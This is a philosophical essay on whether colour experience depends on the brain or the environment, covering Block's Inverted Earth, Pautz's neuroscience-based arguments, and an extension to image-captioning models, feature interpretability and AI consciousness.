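Some hues look like mixtures. Orange, for example, looks both reddish and yellowish. Other hues don't, such as *unique green*, which looks neither bluish nor yellowish. In a 1968 study by Leo Hurvich and colleagues, 50 subjects placed unique green anywhere from 490 to 520 nanometres, a range that covers about a tenth of the visible spectrum. Light that looks purely green to one person must therefore look slightly bluish or yellowish to another.

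In a 1999 paper, *Sexism, Racism, Ageism, and the Nature of Consciousness*, Block used variation in people's colour vision to argue against representationalism without relying on an imaginary planet. Pautz and Stoljar quote his account of the causes in *Introduction*. People's genes give them cones (the colour receptors in the eye) with slightly different sensitivities. The pigment over the centre of the retina varies with age and skin colour, and the parts of the eye in front of the retina absorb different amounts of light in different people. These differences go unnoticed in everyday life but show up on an anomaloscope, a device on which people match a mixture of red and green light to orange light. Women tend to find men's matches too red or too green.

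Suppose a colour chip looks pure blue to Jack and greenish blue to Jill. Block thinks it would be mere prejudice to say that one sex, race or age group sees colours correctly and the others don't. He argues that if Jack and Jill both see the chip correctly, their experiences have the same content. But the experiences differ in phenomenal character, and the supervenience claim rules out such a difference when the content is the same. Block explains the difference by saying that Jack and Jill perceive the same colour in different ways, and that these ways are qualia, which he takes to be features of their brain states.

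Pautz (2013), in *The real trouble for phenomenal externalists*, describes two replies. One, from Tye, Alex Byrne and David Hilbert, is that at least one of the two perceivers is slightly wrong about the chip. This reply needn't favour any group. Watches can all be reliable even if hardly any of them shows exactly the right time, and the errors needn't belong to one brand. The drawback is that we may never know whose experience of the chip is exactly right. Byrne (2006), in *Comments*, discusses a related argument from variation and points out that it is a problem for any view on which small mistakes about colour are common, including views on which colours aren't physical properties.

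The other reply is that the chip has both shades. Jack's visual system responds to one range of surfaces and Jill's to a slightly different range, and the chip falls within both. This reply fits Block's examples, because the differences he lists begin in the eye and so affect which surfaces a person can tell apart.

It is harder to apply to a case Block discussed in 2010, in which the difference comes from attention. If someone looks at two striped patches and attends to the one with slightly lower contrast, the two can appear equal. The person's eyes are the same whichever patch they attend to. Block thinks it would be wrong to call either appearance an illusion. But when two patches that differ in contrast look equal, it seems natural to say the person is misperceiving them, so a representationalist can use the first reply here.

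Pautz agrees with the representationalists that actual variation between people doesn't refute them. This variation also provides little evidence about the traveller. Jack and Jill differ internally, so both sides can expect their experiences to differ, but the sameness premise concerns someone whose brain works as it always did.

### Blue, purple and green

Pautz's own argument starts from similarities among one person's experiences. If you look at a blue card, then a purple one, then a green one, your first experience is more like the second than the third. If the identity claim is true, what the experiences represent should explain this. Pautz argues against *tracking* theories, such as Dretske's and Tye's, which explain content by covariation or indication.

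Defenders of these theories usually identify colours with types of reflectance, where a surface's reflectance is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. But according to Pautz, the reflectances of blue surfaces are no closer to those of purple surfaces than to those of green ones, and if anything are closer to the green. Roughly speaking, blue and green surfaces reflect most strongly in neighbouring parts of the spectrum, whereas purple surfaces reflect light from both ends.

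Activity in the brain seems to match the experiences better. Much of the recent research uses *multivariate pattern analysis*, which measures the pattern of activity across many points in a brain area instead of just the total amount. Pautz cites a 2013 paper in which Brouwer and Heeger sum up the findings for V4, an area of the visual cortex. Similar colours evoke similar patterns there, and when arranged by similarity, the patterns form a circle like the circle of hues. For example, the pattern for a blue object is closer to the pattern for a purple object than to the pattern for a green one.

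This claim is stronger than the claim that every experience has its own brain state. Something in your brain changes when you stop thinking about water and start thinking about aluminium, but nobody concludes that thoughts are narrow. Pautz's argument depends on finding both that the similarities among experiences match the similarities among brain states and that they don't match the similarities among the things the experiences represent.

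Other senses provide further examples. In 2009, Howard and colleagues scanned people's brains while they smelled minty, woody and citrus odours. The researchers chose chemicals that smelled alike but had very different structures. In the posterior piriform cortex, which processes smells, odours that smelled similar produced similar patterns of activity. If the molecules in each group had been alike, that alone could have explained the similar patterns.

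Reported pain intensity doubles as temperature rises from 47 to 50°C, and the firing rate of certain neurons in the touch area of monkeys' brains roughly doubles over the same range. This comparison is less direct than the one for smell because the reports come from people and the firing rates come from monkeys.

### Externalist answers to the mismatch

Externalists can reply that experience misrepresents how similar colours are, or that the relevant physical property may be more complex than a reflectance. Lycan has made replies of this kind, as have Byrne and Tye in *Qualia Ain't in the Head* (2006).

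On the first reply, your experience represents blue as closer to purple than it is, much as two equal lines can look unequal. This would preserve the link between phenomenal character and content, but a tracking theory has to explain how the experience came to represent a similarity that isn't there. Unequal lines exist, so a visual state can regularly respond to them and then occur mistakenly when the lines are equal. If blue surfaces are never closer to purple ones in the relevant way, no visual state could have come to represent this closeness by responding to it.

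The second reply is more promising. Tye suggests that every colour is made up of one or two of four features (reddishness, greenishness, yellowishness and bluishness), each of which is a complicated property of surfaces. *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation* (Pautz 2006) gives a deliberately crude version of this idea. A surface is reddish if it reflects more long-wave than middle-wave light, and yellowish if it reflects more long-wave and middle-wave light together than short-wave light. By the same scheme, a bluish surface would reflect more short-wave light than the other two together. Blue and purple surfaces would have this feature, and green surfaces wouldn't.

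Tye can accept that we would never group surfaces in this way if our eyes and brains didn't make these particular comparisons, and still hold that the grouping picks out an objective property. Weighing between 60 and 63 kilograms, for example, is an objective property even if it interests only boxers and their trainers. On his view, evolution gave us a visual system that picks out certain objective properties from the many that surfaces have.

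A philosopher who denies that colours are reflectances can avoid the mismatch more simply, by saying that blue itself is more like purple than like green. *Naive realists*, who hold that perception puts us in direct contact with things around us, often think of colours as objective properties that we can't explain in other terms. *In Defense of the Armchair* argues that they can therefore explain the findings without changing their theory. Berger instead thinks the findings count only against theories that assign content to each perceptual state separately, and so support his own holistic theory.

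In *No problem*, Hilbert and Colin Klein reply to Pautz's 2013 argument. They defend tracking theories without believing that they are true, although they find parts of the view plausible, including the claim that experiences represent the external world. Pautz (2014) answers in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism* that the view still conflicts with decades of research.

### Same surface, different brains

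Pautz (2006) builds a counterexample from the evidence about the brain, using the *opponent process* theory of colour vision. On this theory, the brain combines signals from the three types of cone into two channels. We have a reddish experience when activity in the first channel is above its resting level, and a greenish one when it is below. The second channel does the same for yellowish and bluish. For example, a level of +0.6 in the first channel and −0.4 in the second goes with a purple that looks 60% reddish and 40% bluish. We see unique green, which looks neither yellowish nor bluish, when the first channel is below its resting level and the second is exactly at rest. Nothing normally looks reddish green, because a channel can't be above and below its resting level at the same time.

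The evidence for these channels is mixed. Researchers inferred how the channels respond largely from people's judgements about which lights cancel out a given hue, so it's no surprise that the channels fit the way colours look. Cells that relay signals from the eye to the cortex combine the cone signals in roughly the right way, but their activity doesn't match the responses inferred for the channels. The colour-sensitive cells in the cortex don't seem to fall into separate classes either. Pautz admits his version of the theory is too simple, and says he could make the same argument with taste or pain.

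He imagines Maxwell, an ordinary human, and Twin Maxwell, who belongs to a counterpart of our species that evolved slightly differently. Their cones are the same, but the wiring behind the cones differs. When they look at an orange square, both of Maxwell's channels are above their resting level, while Twin Maxwell's first channel is above its resting level and his second is at rest. The theory therefore predicts that the square looks orange to Maxwell and pure red to Twin Maxwell. They would also behave a little differently, since in some tests Twin Maxwell would be less ready to group the square with others that Maxwell finds very similar.

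But the same property of the square causes both brain states, and each state evolved to indicate that property. On Dretske's and Tye's theories, the two experiences therefore represent the same colour and so have the same phenomenal character. Maxwell and Twin Maxwell are like two thermometers in which different heights of mercury represent the same temperature.

The replies to Block's 1999 argument don't work against this case. Neither visual system is faulty, and each serves its owner equally well, so there is no reason to say that either Maxwell or Twin Maxwell misperceives the square. Nor can they be seeing two different shades of the square, because Pautz stipulates that their brain states respond to the same property. Tye's four features don't distinguish them either, since both respond to the same combination of reddishness and yellowishness. An externalist could doubt the prediction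 about how the square looks to Twin Maxwell, but would then have to explain why Twin Maxwell sorts colours differently.

If Pautz is right about this case, differences in the brain can affect phenomenal character in ways that tracking theories don't account for. But in Inverted Earth, the brain stays the same and the surroundings differ. Pautz says the evidence for the channels shows only that the brain helps determine what experiences are like. A *two-factor theory*, on which phenomenal character depends on both the brain state and its usual outside cause, gives the right result for Maxwell and can still allow the traveller's qualia to change.

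| | Maxwell and Twin Maxwell, looking at the square | The traveller on Earth and settled, looking at the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Brain state | different | the same |
| Usual outside cause | the same | different |
| If only the usual cause matters | looks the same | looks different |
| If both matter | looks different | looks different |
| If only the brain matters | looks different | looks the same |

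Pautz has three objections to two-factor theories. First, nobody has stated a general rule for working out which colour a person experiences from their brain state and its usual cause. Second, such a theory would allow two people disposed to behave in the same way to have different colour experiences, which he finds implausible. Third, like Bartlett, he thinks that the intuition behind Twin Earth has no counterpart for what colours look like.

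The first objection is a serious one, but it targets a theory that its defenders have yet to work out. The other two wouldn't persuade someone like Lycan, who already accepts that the traveller's qualia could change without affecting his behaviour. None of the three is an experimental result, so the last step from the evidence to the sameness premise has to be a philosophical argument.

More brain scans wouldn't settle whether colour experience follows the brain or the surroundings. The V4 studies tested people in their normal surroundings, where a given brain state and its usual outside cause occur together. If we could scan the traveller on his last day on Earth and again 50 years later on Inverted Earth, the sky would produce the same pattern of brain activity both times because of the lenses, as Block and Lycan would both predict.

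The similarities among colours don't settle the matter either. Suppose all the traveller's hues turned into their opposites. The things he calls "blue", "purple" and "green" would now look yellow, yellowish green and red, respectively. Yellow is more like yellowish green than like red, so his experience of "blue" things would still be more like his experience of "purple" things than of "green" ones, and the patterns in his brain would match his experiences as well as they did on Earth.

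The evidence can still support the sameness premise indirectly. If the brain explains how our colour experiences compare with each other, it is simpler to suppose that it also explains the rest of their character than to bring in the surroundings just for that. But a strong enough argument for externalism could outweigh this appeal to simplicity.

### How a brain alone could experience a round tomato

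Pautz thinks externalists have such an argument, though not a decisive one. It concerns shape. Suppose you are looking at a tomato against a white background. Your experience presents something round, and it is hard to see how an experience exactly like it could present only a triangle. This is true even if you are hallucinating and nothing round is there.

Suppose a brain like the one Harman described forms by chance in empty space, without eyes or a body. For five minutes it happens to be in the state your brain is in when you look at the tomato. If phenomenal character is narrow, this brain has an experience just like yours, so it too has an experience of something round. But it has never been in contact with anything round, it has no ancestors that were, and its activity isn't round either. Covariation and evolutionary history therefore can't explain why its experience represents roundness,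 and Pautz argues that no other physical relation could.

Tracking theories easily explain ordinary experiences of shape. You experience a tomato as round because your visual system responds to round things. The tomato's redness appears to fill the same round area, so it seems natural to explain colour experience in the same way and conclude that it depends on the surroundings too.

Pautz himself accepts that representing roundness in experience is a relation that we can't reduce to any other. The relation still depends on the brain, because a certain brain state is enough to put someone in this relation to roundness. This view keeps phenomenal character narrow and is compatible with materialism, but it is unclear why a particular pattern of firing should give someone an experience of a circle and not of a square. Pautz admits that the connection can look arbitrary.

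Others question the externalist's explanation of the ordinary case. Chalmers extends his idea of Eden from colours to shapes, suggesting that physical tomatoes lack the simple roundness they seem to have. If nothing has ever had this property, contact with round things can't explain how anyone represents it. Papineau denies that we are aware of any spatial properties in introspection. In a passage that opens Pautz, *An Argument Against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience*, he says that when he sees a yellow ball to the left of a red cube, the relation he is aware of "is not itself a spatial relation". His view avoids having to connect the brain with external shapes, but it is hard to describe what seeing the ball and the cube is like without saying that the ball seems to be on the left.

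Block's position is less extreme. He allows that some visual experiences may have to represent certain shapes and positions, but holds that colour qualia don't consist in representing anything. Pautz objects that the redness you experience can seem to fill a round area, yet on Block's view it is a quality of your brain state, which isn't round.

The puzzle threatens the sameness premise only if colour and shape must work the same way. The lenses change the colours that reach the traveller's eyes but not the shapes, so on any of these theories his experience of a round tomato can still represent roundness. Externalists extend their conclusion about shape to colour, while Pautz extends his conclusion about colour, smell and pain to shape. Someone could accept both starting points but reject both extensions, and hold that what it is like to see a circle depends partly on contact with circles,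 while what it is like to see blue depends only on the brain. They would have to explain how an experience with such different sources can present a single red, round thing, but they could still agree with Block that the sky looks the same to the traveller after 50 years.

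## Artificial systems trained in one environment and used in another

Scientists can't easily separate a person's brain state from its usual outside cause, but an engineer can do this with an artificial neural network. A network that processes photographs receives only numbers, which a camera can change before they reach it. Philosophers writing about whether such networks represent anything have discussed Twin Earth and Swampman. The example that follows extends Block's Inverted Earth story and does not come from that literature.

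Suppose engineers on Earth train a model to write captions for photographs. A photograph consists of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. The model combines these with millions of other numbers, its *weights*, and training adjusts the weights in many small steps to make the right caption more likely. Engineers on Inverted Earth train a second model, using a camera that swaps the colours back. Their yellow sky therefore produces the same pixel numbers as Earth's blue one. The captions match too, because the locals call their sky "blue". If both teams start with the same weights and use the same training procedure and picture order, they carry out the same arithmetic at every step and end up with identical weights.

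The swap is easier to arrange for a camera than for human eyes. Exchanging the red and blue values in each pixel turns a sky-blue pixel of 90, 150 and 210 into an orange one of 210, 150 and 90. It leaves greys unchanged, and doing it twice restores the original picture. This would give Inverted Earth an orange sky, as in Harman's version, but the argument only needs some exact swap, so the asymmetry of human colour space is not a problem here and the story can keep its yellow sky.

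Researchers call a pattern of activity inside a network a *feature*. Suppose the first model has a feature, F, that becomes active when the camera points at something blue and seldom otherwise. In the second model, the same feature becomes active when the camera points at something yellow. A covariation theory implies that F represents blue in the first model and yellow in the second. A history-based theory that counts training as a kind of selection can have the same implication, since F helped the first model deal with blue things and the second deal with yellow things. On a narrow theory, F has the same content in both.

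This differs from Dretske's answer about Block's twins because the twins share ancestors, while the two models have none and were trained among differently coloured things.

### What training selects for

F might instead represent only a pattern of pixel numbers, and no colour in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a reason to think so. They start from Stevan Harnad's 1990 puzzle about how a computer's symbols could have meaning apart from what people give them. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could look up one unknown word after another without learning what any of them referred to. Modern networks use lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of symbols, but the same puzzle applies to them.

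The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for a state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because the information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written.

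The second condition is harder for some image models to meet. CLIP, for example, learns to produce similar vectors for a photograph and its caption, and dissimilar vectors for a photograph and a different photograph's caption. The training does not check the captions against the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP has no function concerning things in the world, and so does not represent them.

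The caption model resembles CLIP in this respect. It does well if its words match the words in a file, whereas our ancestors did well or badly depending on the fruit they picked. This is the relevant difference in explaining why F doesn't represent blue. The reason can't be that the model's training would have gone just as well on either planet, because natural selection would also have gone just as well if our ancestors had lived on Inverted Earth with inverting lenses in their eyes.

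Coelho Mollo and Millière think a second stage of training can supply what is missing. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rank a model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. Developers train another network, the *reward model*, to predict such rankings, and then adjust the original model so that its answers score well. Suppose both teams do this. Graders on Earth approve of "The sky is blue" because their sky is blue, while graders on Inverted Earth approve of the same sentence because their sky is yellow and "blue" means yellow in their language. The two models get the same scores and still have identical weights, but F has helped one to say true things about blue objects and the other to say true things about yellow objects.

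*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a similar definition of success. An outcome is successful if outcomes of that kind helped, in the system's past, to create or reinforce the behaviour that led to it. This leaves some doubt about F's function, because high scores from the reward model were the direct reinforcement for the model's answers. If the graders shared a false belief, answers that repeated it would have scored well. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a model's immediate function may differ from its ultimate one, and that developers use the scores to get true answers.

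Others doubt that this solves the puzzle. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the important question is how representations connect with things in the world, but thinks it remains unanswered. Harnad argues on his blog, Skywritings, that words can pass on meaning only to those who have already connected some words with direct experience. In 1990 he proposed connecting a computer's symbols to sensory representations, so an image model such as CLIP should interest him more than a model trained only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rank them the other way round, because a chatbot trained only on text can have the right kind of feedback, which CLIP lacks.

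### The first model moves to Inverted Earth

Suppose engineers take the first model to Inverted Earth and connect it to the colour-swapping camera. They have frozen its weights, so it computes exactly as it did before. The yellow sky activates F, and the model prints "a blue sky".

If training on Earth gave F the function of indicating blue, a history-based theory implies that F still represents blue and so misrepresents the sky. The error will last as long as the weights are frozen, because training has ended. A covariation theory implies that F misrepresents the sky at first but may come to represent yellow, since yellow things now regularly cause it. The frozen weights don't prevent this, just as the traveller's unchanged brain doesn't prevent his intentional contents from shifting.

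Copies make the covariation theory harder to apply. Unlike a person, a model can run on Earth and Inverted Earth at the same time, in separate copies. If each copy has its own normal surroundings, F represents blue in the copy on Earth and yellow in the copy on Inverted Earth. But a company might start a new copy for each photograph and delete it afterwards, and it is unclear what would count as normal surroundings for a copy that lasts two seconds. If the content belongs to the model as a whole, both F and the feature for bananas seem to represent *blue or yellow*, as happens at the traveller's halfway point. A history-based theory avoids this problem because all the copies result from the same training.

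The engineers might instead unfreeze the weights and keep training. The model would get the same pixels and captions as at home, so its weights would change in the same way. But F would now persist because it helped with yellow things. A history-based theorist who gives enough importance to recent training should say that F comes to represent yellow. Dretske could reject the content-shift premise because 50 years is a short time in human evolution, but a theory of the same general kind might imply that content shifts after a week in a model that learns quickly.

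Without the swapping camera, the model would be more like Harman's lens-wearer. It would get colours wrong at first and need further training to write captions as the locals do. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gives some reason to expect that it would still differ internally from a model trained there from the start. In 20 paired experiments, networks with different early training were later trained on the same data. Most pairs came to behave alike but kept substantial internal differences, which lasted through a test of 50,000 further updates. Even perfect adaptation in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that two networks match internally.

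### Weights produced by chance

A random number generator could in principle produce the same weights as the trained models. For a small network with a million 16-bit weights, the odds are one in 2 to the power of 16 million, though Swampman's origin is hardly more likely. The resulting model would write captions as well as the trained models do, despite having had no training.

On a history-based theory, the features of a model whose weights arose by chance represent nothing when it first runs, because success in training doesn't explain why it has those weights. Nobody trains a downloaded copy of a model either, but the copy has its weights because the original's weights did well in training.

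*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses the Swampman problem to argue that evolutionary history can't be the only source of content. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, it allows a system without a history to gain content once it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. The chance model wouldn't qualify while its weights are frozen, because it doesn't learn. Unfreezing them might not help much, because feedback would have little to correct in a model that already does well. The theory would have to specify whether feedback that leaves successful weights unchanged is enough.

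The table shows what F represents when the weights are frozen after any training, assuming the training rewarded success with things in the world.

| | Trained and used on Earth | Trained and used on Inverted Earth | Trained on Earth, used for years on Inverted Earth | Produced by chance, used for years on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariation theory | blue | yellow | yellow | blue |
| History-based theory, training counts | blue | yellow | blue | nothing |
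| History-based theory, only evolution counts | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Narrow theory | the same content | the same content | the same content | the same content |

### What the printed word refers to

Even if F represents nothing, the word "blue" in the model's captions might refer to a colour because of how people have used it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend this possibility for models trained on text. They compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who sends the same words in a message. Luke has read one short article about Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. The ants' tracks aren't about anyone, but Luke's message is still about Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

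A language model also gets its words from people who used them to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words, but they don't claim to answer it decisively. If it can belong, the first model's "blue" refers to blue and the second model's "blue" refers to yellow, even though the two models are identical. They also mention that a model might belong to several communities because its training text comes from many places, which could leave unsettled what its words refer to. A model trained on text from both planets would be an extreme case of this.

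Critics doubt that a model meets the conditions for borrowing a word. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that, according to the philosopher Saul Kripke, speakers who borrow a name must intend to use it as the people they got it from did. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point about Putnam, and adds that an inherited link to human language may not be enough unless the model also has functions that involve the world. The intention Kripke describes is hard to find in a model that only writes captions.

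Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible*, also approach AI systems through externalism, but they think existing externalist theories focus too much on humans. A theory less focused on humans might not require the intentions that Kripke and Putnam had in mind. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Patrick Butlin holds that externalism supports the claim that chatbots' words refer, but not the same claim about language models in general.

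This dispute about words doesn't settle what F represents. If the moved model joined the local speech community, its word "blue" might come to mean yellow while F still represented blue. Its captions would then be true even though F misrepresented the colour, much as Dretske's traveller has true beliefs and false experiences.

### Labelling a feature

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often say that a feature is "about" something. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two kinds of evidence for such labels: what activates the feature, and what the feature does, which researchers can test by changing its activity and watching the output. A 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet used both. It found a feature that became active for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it,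 the model kept mentioning the bridge.

Researchers using the same methods would label F differently on the two planets. They would find that blue things activate it on Earth and yellow things activate it on Inverted Earth, even though the weights are the same. Amplifying F would make the model print "blue" more often, but researchers couldn't tell from that which colour the word stood for.

Researchers trained a network on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. They could tell from the network's activity whether there was a black disc on a particular square. When they altered that activity to indicate a white disc, the network chose moves that suited a white disc. Suppose a club played the same games with the colours reversed, as on Inverted Earth, so that White moved first. Lists that gave only the squares would be the same,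 and so would a network trained on them. The label "black disc on e4" is therefore correct only because Black usually moves first, whereas "first player's disc on e4" would be correct for both sets of games.

Chalmers sees externalism as an obstacle to interpreting AI systems and suggests ways around it. Researchers can include facts about the surroundings in their interpretation or settle for narrow content. They can also combine the two, for example by describing water as "the clear liquid around here" when they don't know which liquid that is. The Othello label that works for both clubs is this kind of description.

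For practical purposes, anyone who labels a network's feature should state which environment the label is based on. A network that sorts apples, for example, might have a feature that responds to brown spots. In the variety used for training, the spots meant that an apple was ripe, but in the variety it now sorts, they mean disease. On a history-based theory, the feature represents ripeness and is now usually wrong, while on a covariation theory, it may have come to represent disease. Someone deciding whether to trust the network needs to know what the spots meant in training and what they mean now, and the label "ripe" alone would hide the change.

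A feature might also have no accurate short label. In a Brains blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's unusual training could give its states contents that don't match any human concept. F might respond to some mixture of hue, smoothness and position in the picture that blue things usually have, and that has no name in either planet's language.

### If such a model had experiences

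None of this shows that an image model has experiences. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without being conscious or having a mind. Representationalists such as Dretske and Tye can agree, since they require more than content for an experience. We can use Inverted Earth to work out what the character of a model's colour experiences would depend on if it had any.

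If training fixes content and the identity claim is true, the two sky photographs would look different in colour to the first two models, despite their identical weights and input. If phenomenal character is narrow, the photographs would look the same to both. Evidence for either answer would be even harder to find than in the traveller's case, because the caption model doesn't remember earlier photographs. A chatbot with a memory could say that the sky looked the way it always had, but it has learned from human writing about colour and might say this whether or not it had experiences.

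Two models with identical weights carry out the same computation, but they may not be internal duplicates, because they might run on different kinds of chip. Block's 2026 article "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" concerns this difference between a computation and the physical processes that carry it out. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block argues that many theories of consciousness overlook the possibility that the biological processes underlying the brain's computations are necessary for consciousness. If they are necessary, a computer could run the same computation as a conscious brain and have no experiences. Even if computers could be conscious, two models with the same weights might differ in experience because their hardware differed, so to be sure of having duplicates, the engineers would have to match the hardware as well as the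 weights.

Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* lists Block among those who think that AI consciousness is far off, if it is possible at all. It also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% by 2100. Inverted Earth gives neither side much support. The traveller's brain keeps both the same computations and the same biological material throughout, so the case can't show which keeps his qualia the same. Someone could accept Block's account of the traveller and still believe that a silicon computer running the right program would see blue as he does.
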